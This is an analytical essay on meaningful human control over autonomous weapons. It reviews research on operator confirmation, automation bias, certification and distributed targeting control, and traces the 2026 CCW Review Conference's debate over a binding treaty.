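Ilse Verdiesen and Virginia Dignum studied the same question by asking people instead of analysing documents. They held two online panels during the Covid-19 pandemic and got usable answers from 12 experts in defence, research, policy, industry and campaigning. The experts considered an armed drone that protects soldiers while they clear a road of bombs. They ranked six options for what the drone should do when it detected a threat, discussed the values involved, and then ranked the options again.

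The drone that only warns the soldiers ranked first both before and after the discussion. Two versions that ask permission to fire came next, followed by two that fire automatically. The answer that none of the options was acceptable came last. The discussion changed only the order of the two automatic versions.

The experts also chose relevant values from a list of 16. Verdiesen and Dignum highlight eight: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. Five of these are among the seven most frequent values in the 2018 documents, which is some evidence that Riebe and colleagues found qualities that matter to people in the field. The other two of the seven, time and productivity, were not on the panels' list. Some experts did mention time in the sense of speed, naming a quick response to the threat as an advantage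 and a late one as a disadvantage.

The panels differed from the documents on trust, which has only 13 codings although Verdiesen and Dignum consider it crucial. MHC did better than in 2018, but this may be because the researchers had put the term on the list.

In two of the options, the drone identified the attackers with 99% confidence. In the discussion, military participants thought this made the system more reliable, while an expert in computer vision found 99% too uncertain. This disagreement would not show up in a count, because a coder would mark both remarks as "reliability".

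Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, write that experts in the panels most consistently selected human control, predictability and accountability. This overstates the result, because Verdiesen and Dignum do not rank the eight values. But Nayak and colleagues rightly add that the study shows which values people find relevant, not how much weight each should have.

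Riebe and co-authors had to choose the weights for their score of human control over cyber weapons themselves. They gave the ability to override a system 30% and the time available for it 10%. The 2018 counts would suggest the opposite order, with 77 codings for time and 22 for intervention. Speakers may rarely mention a value because it matters little to them, or because they think it too obvious to need arguing.

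## What the authors conclude for weapon design and arms control

Riebe, Schmid and Reuter use the values they found in the 2018 documents to advise the engineers who design weapons and the diplomats who might restrict them. Their case for the design advice has three premises:

- Designers can build values such as predictability into a weapon, above all into the interface through which an operator supervises it.
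- The Geneva debate shows which values human control depends on.
- Enough time to intervene is among the most important of these values.

Riebe and colleagues conclude that a weapon should not fire automatically once its software has identified a target. The operator should be able to intervene, and an interface where the operator must answer yes or no before an attack may do more to keep people in charge. The display should list the steps the system took to detect the target. Operators need training, and commanders need situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening around the weapon and what is likely to happen next. Developers who train image-recognition software should record and evaluate the individual steps and talk openly about systematic errors.

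### From counting values to giving advice

The weakest premise is that the debate shows what control depends on, because people can mention a value often without caring much about it. The authors also don't follow their own ranking. An obligatory yes or no is a form of intervention and the display supplies accurate information, two values that speakers mentioned far less often than productivity.

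Some speakers' arguments support the advice better than document counts do. For example, the ICRC's legal case for leaving time to call off an attack does not depend on how many documents mention time.

Researchers could test whether a confirmation step helps operators stop bad attacks by running the same simulated attacks with and without the step and counting how many wrong targets the operators reject. Such experiments would belong to the empirical part of value sensitive design, which Riebe and her co-authors did not undertake. Their advice is accordingly tentative, saying that confirmation "might reduce" bias towards the technology and that the yes/no choice "may ensure" human authority.

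### Three seconds per target

Consider a hypothetical case. A group of drones marks 20 vehicles as targets within 60 seconds, and one operator has to answer yes or no for each. That leaves three seconds per vehicle. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, because the operator has to study the image, compare it with a map and look for people nearby, there is time for two. The other 18 attacks must wait or go ahead on a yes that means very little. The number of operators needed to check every target in time is:

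operators = targets × seconds per check / seconds available = 20 × 30 / 60 = 10

An obligatory choice therefore protects people near the target only if there is also a limit on how many targets each operator handles. The authors do not propose such a limit, but they ask developers to weigh timely intervention against speed, and they favour the operator's situational awareness. Maintaining that awareness in this case would mean fewer targets, more operators or slower attacks.

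The effect of overloading the operator also depends on what the weapon does when it gets no response. Holding fire only delays the attack, but if the weapon attacks by default, the operator has only a veto and cannot use it when there is the most to check. The word "obligatory" suggests that the authors want the weapon to hold fire, though they do not say so explicitly.

In 2018 the United States warned of a related problem, that an operator might approve a system's recommendations by reflex. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews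 were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

Riebe and colleagues were aware of the problem and proposed combining the yes/no choice with situational awareness and training. The accident shows that training can also make the bias worse. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research on automation bias in 2010, found it in both experts and beginners and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had somewhat more hopeful results from an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, but the effect levelled off among those who knew most. However, the experiment surveyed members of the public rather than soldiers under attack.

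The authors count reliability among the values that favour control, but it makes this harder. An operator who has seen the software get 500 targets right has less reason to look closely at the next one. A list of detection steps might help, though the operator would need longer than three seconds to read it. The list could show, for example, that the software recognised a "tank" mainly by its tracks, which a bulldozer also has.

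### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings drew a different conclusion from human weakness. In a 2019 article on whether the goal should be meaningful human control or "meaningful human certification", she argued that people under the stress of combat make mistakes that a machine might avoid. If tests show that a system selects targets more accurately than human operators do, she considers its use consistent with international humanitarian law. In her view, the important human decision comes before the battle, when people test the weapon and certify it for a particular use.

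Riebe and colleagues report this argument without rebutting it, and conclude from it that research needs a culture of openness about errors. But the argument could also undermine their main recommendation, because if the machine is better than the person, asking the person could make matters worse.

Cummings's comparison is strongest where the alternative is a person choosing targets alone, and weaker where a person checks the machine's choice. Under a yes/no rule, an attack goes ahead only if the software proposes the target and the operator agrees. If the software wrongly marks 2 vehicles in 100, a poor operator may stop neither attack, but cannot add a third vehicle to the list. The operator's mistakes at this stage lead to missed or late attacks, not to extra wrong ones. A missed or late attack can still be serious, for instance if the target is a missile heading for a city. People may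 also test the software less carefully because they expect the operator to catch its errors.

Certification tests show how a weapon performs under test conditions, which an enemy has good reason to change, for example by hiding rocket launchers inside civilian trucks. A certificate would have to specify where, against what and for how long the weapon may operate, and somebody would have to notice when those conditions no longer held. So certification could reduce how often an operator has to step in, but it would not remove the need for control during use.

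### Control before the final decision

Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, objected to the focus on the moment of attack. Armed forces such as those of NATO countries carry out targeting in six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets, specialists match weapons to them, a commander decides and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. She observed that the debate on autonomous weapons dealt mostly with the fifth phase, the mission itself. She considered "distributed control", spread over many people and stages, a more practical idea than one operator's control over one weapon.

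A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud cannot see the target building and has to trust that others identified it correctly and estimated the harm to civilians. A yes/no button in the cockpit would add little control. But someone who removed the building from the target list the day before would have exercised a good deal of control without touching a weapon.

Riebe and her co-authors accept part of this. They cite Ekelhof and add that procedures outside planning and execution, such as testing software and hardware, are also critical. But their most concrete proposals, the confirmation step and the display, concern the fifth phase. For a strike planned days ahead, the earlier phases probably deserve more attention. Those phases help less with a weapon that finds its own targets after launch, because nobody will have examined the particular vehicle or building beforehand.

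Spreading control over many people also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, suggests that collective responsibility may help. He would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop entirely, but he argues that some "on-the-loop" weapons, which a person supervises and can stop, may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. On this view, a weapon does not always need an explicit yes or no from a person.

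Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom Riebe and colleagues cite on training, asked what human control is supposed to achieve. They gave the human three roles: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, to ensure that somebody can be held legally responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They combined these roles with a scale of control by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

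| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person |

The yes/no choice is level 3. In the hypothetical case with 20 vehicles, it would serve all three roles badly, because an operator with three seconds is a poor fail-safe, hardly deliberates, and could not fairly be blamed if one of the vehicles turned out to be an ambulance. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default and allow weaker control only in exceptional cases, such as defence against incoming missiles. Their approach suits the variety of weapons better than a single interface rule, but states would have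 to agree on the exceptions.

### The argument for arms control

Riebe and colleagues suggest that states could reach working definitions by focusing on the critical functions. They also advise states to look for common ground on real examples of lethal autonomous weapons, although describing these openly is risky, presumably because governments do not want to reveal what their weapons can do.

Riebe and co-authors found that economic and military arguments did not necessarily support meaningful human control (MHC). Network-centric warfare, for instance, spreads decisions across linked forces and machines, while MHC puts a human above the machine. They conclude that restrictions on software cannot rest on economic interest or military advantage. But companies and armed forces still have to take part in the deliberation, since they are perhaps the most important actors.

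The authors infer interests from arguments too quickly. Their evidence is largely about which words occurred together in the documents, and armed forces have reasons of their own to want control. A commander does not want a weapon that may attack friendly troops or start a fight the government was trying to avoid. The authors also do not explain why a company or an army that benefits from less control would give up that advantage after deliberating. Their argument needs either an incentive, such as procurement rules that reward controllable weapons, or an authority that can impose limits.

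In a 2017 article, the political scientist Frank Sauer and the physicist Jürgen Altmann argued that autonomous weapons endanger stability between rival powers. If two opposing systems respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm may become an exchange of fire before anyone can stop it. Each side may also feel pressure to strike first, for fear of losing its forces if it waits. Governments therefore have a security interest in regulation, even if they don't care about the ethical case. Riebe and colleagues mention the danger of a first strike in their literature review, but they do not use it as a basis for arms control.

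Sauer's argument is a good reason to doubt that military interest always works against restrictions, but states may still not agree to them. Two rivals may both be safer if neither deploys such weapons, yet each may gain an advantage by deploying them if the other does not. Each will then hesitate to promise not to deploy them unless it can check that the other keeps its promise.

Checking whether a drone waits for human approval is difficult because the same drone can run software that does or software that doesn't, and an update may be enough to switch between them. Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 that armed forces keep tamper-proof records of each attack, including the sensor data and the operator's commands, which investigators could request afterwards. Such records could show that an operator pressed "yes" after only two seconds, which is some evidence about the quality of the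 decision.

In a 2025 study of twenty defence firms, Riebe concluded that, without specifications and verification, nothing shows that human control will be meaningful. If a firm promises only to keep a "human in the loop", for example, a buyer or an inspector still doesn't know what the operator sees, how long the operator has to decide, or what the weapon does if the link fails. This position is stricter than the 2020 paper's call for deliberation, because it calls for something that companies can disclose and outsiders can test.

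### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had a chance to move from discussion to negotiation at their Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start that year.

A protocol would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two proposed timetables for the treaty talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the faster one. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, released the slower one on 23 October.

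| Text | Task | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Negotiate and submit a draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Negotiate a draft protocol | 15 days each in 2027 and 2028 |
| Conference outcome | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus | By 2028 |

About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks ended only after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

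Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, says in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that by Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, the sign of disagreement. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". States also argued over whether the new text should mainly clarify existing law or add to it.

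On Friday, supporters of a treaty gradually retreated from a "framework protocol" to an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Part of this account relies on what delegates said in the corridors, but Reuters also describes hours of overnight wrangling over a few words.

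The outcome gives states two more years to work on an instrument and leaves open whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

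These events cast doubt on how much definitions can achieve. In September the expert group agreed on a characterisation based on the critical functions, much as Riebe and colleagues recommended. Ten weeks later the conference stalled over whether to negotiate binding limits at all. A treaty may need a common definition, but the lack of one was not the main obstacle.

The authors' doubts about military and economic interests are better supported, since the three opponents that Reuters names are all big arms producers. But making arms does not determine a government's position, since Belgium and Brazil also have arms industries and both called for negotiations.

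Some observers now want states to prepare a treaty outside the CCW, where no single government could block it. The precedent is landmines. After the CCW agreed only limited restrictions on them in 1996, a group of states negotiated a full ban on anti-personnel mines elsewhere and signed it the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members and put pressure on companies in their countries, but it would do little about the danger Sauer describes, which arises between the military powers most likely to stay out.
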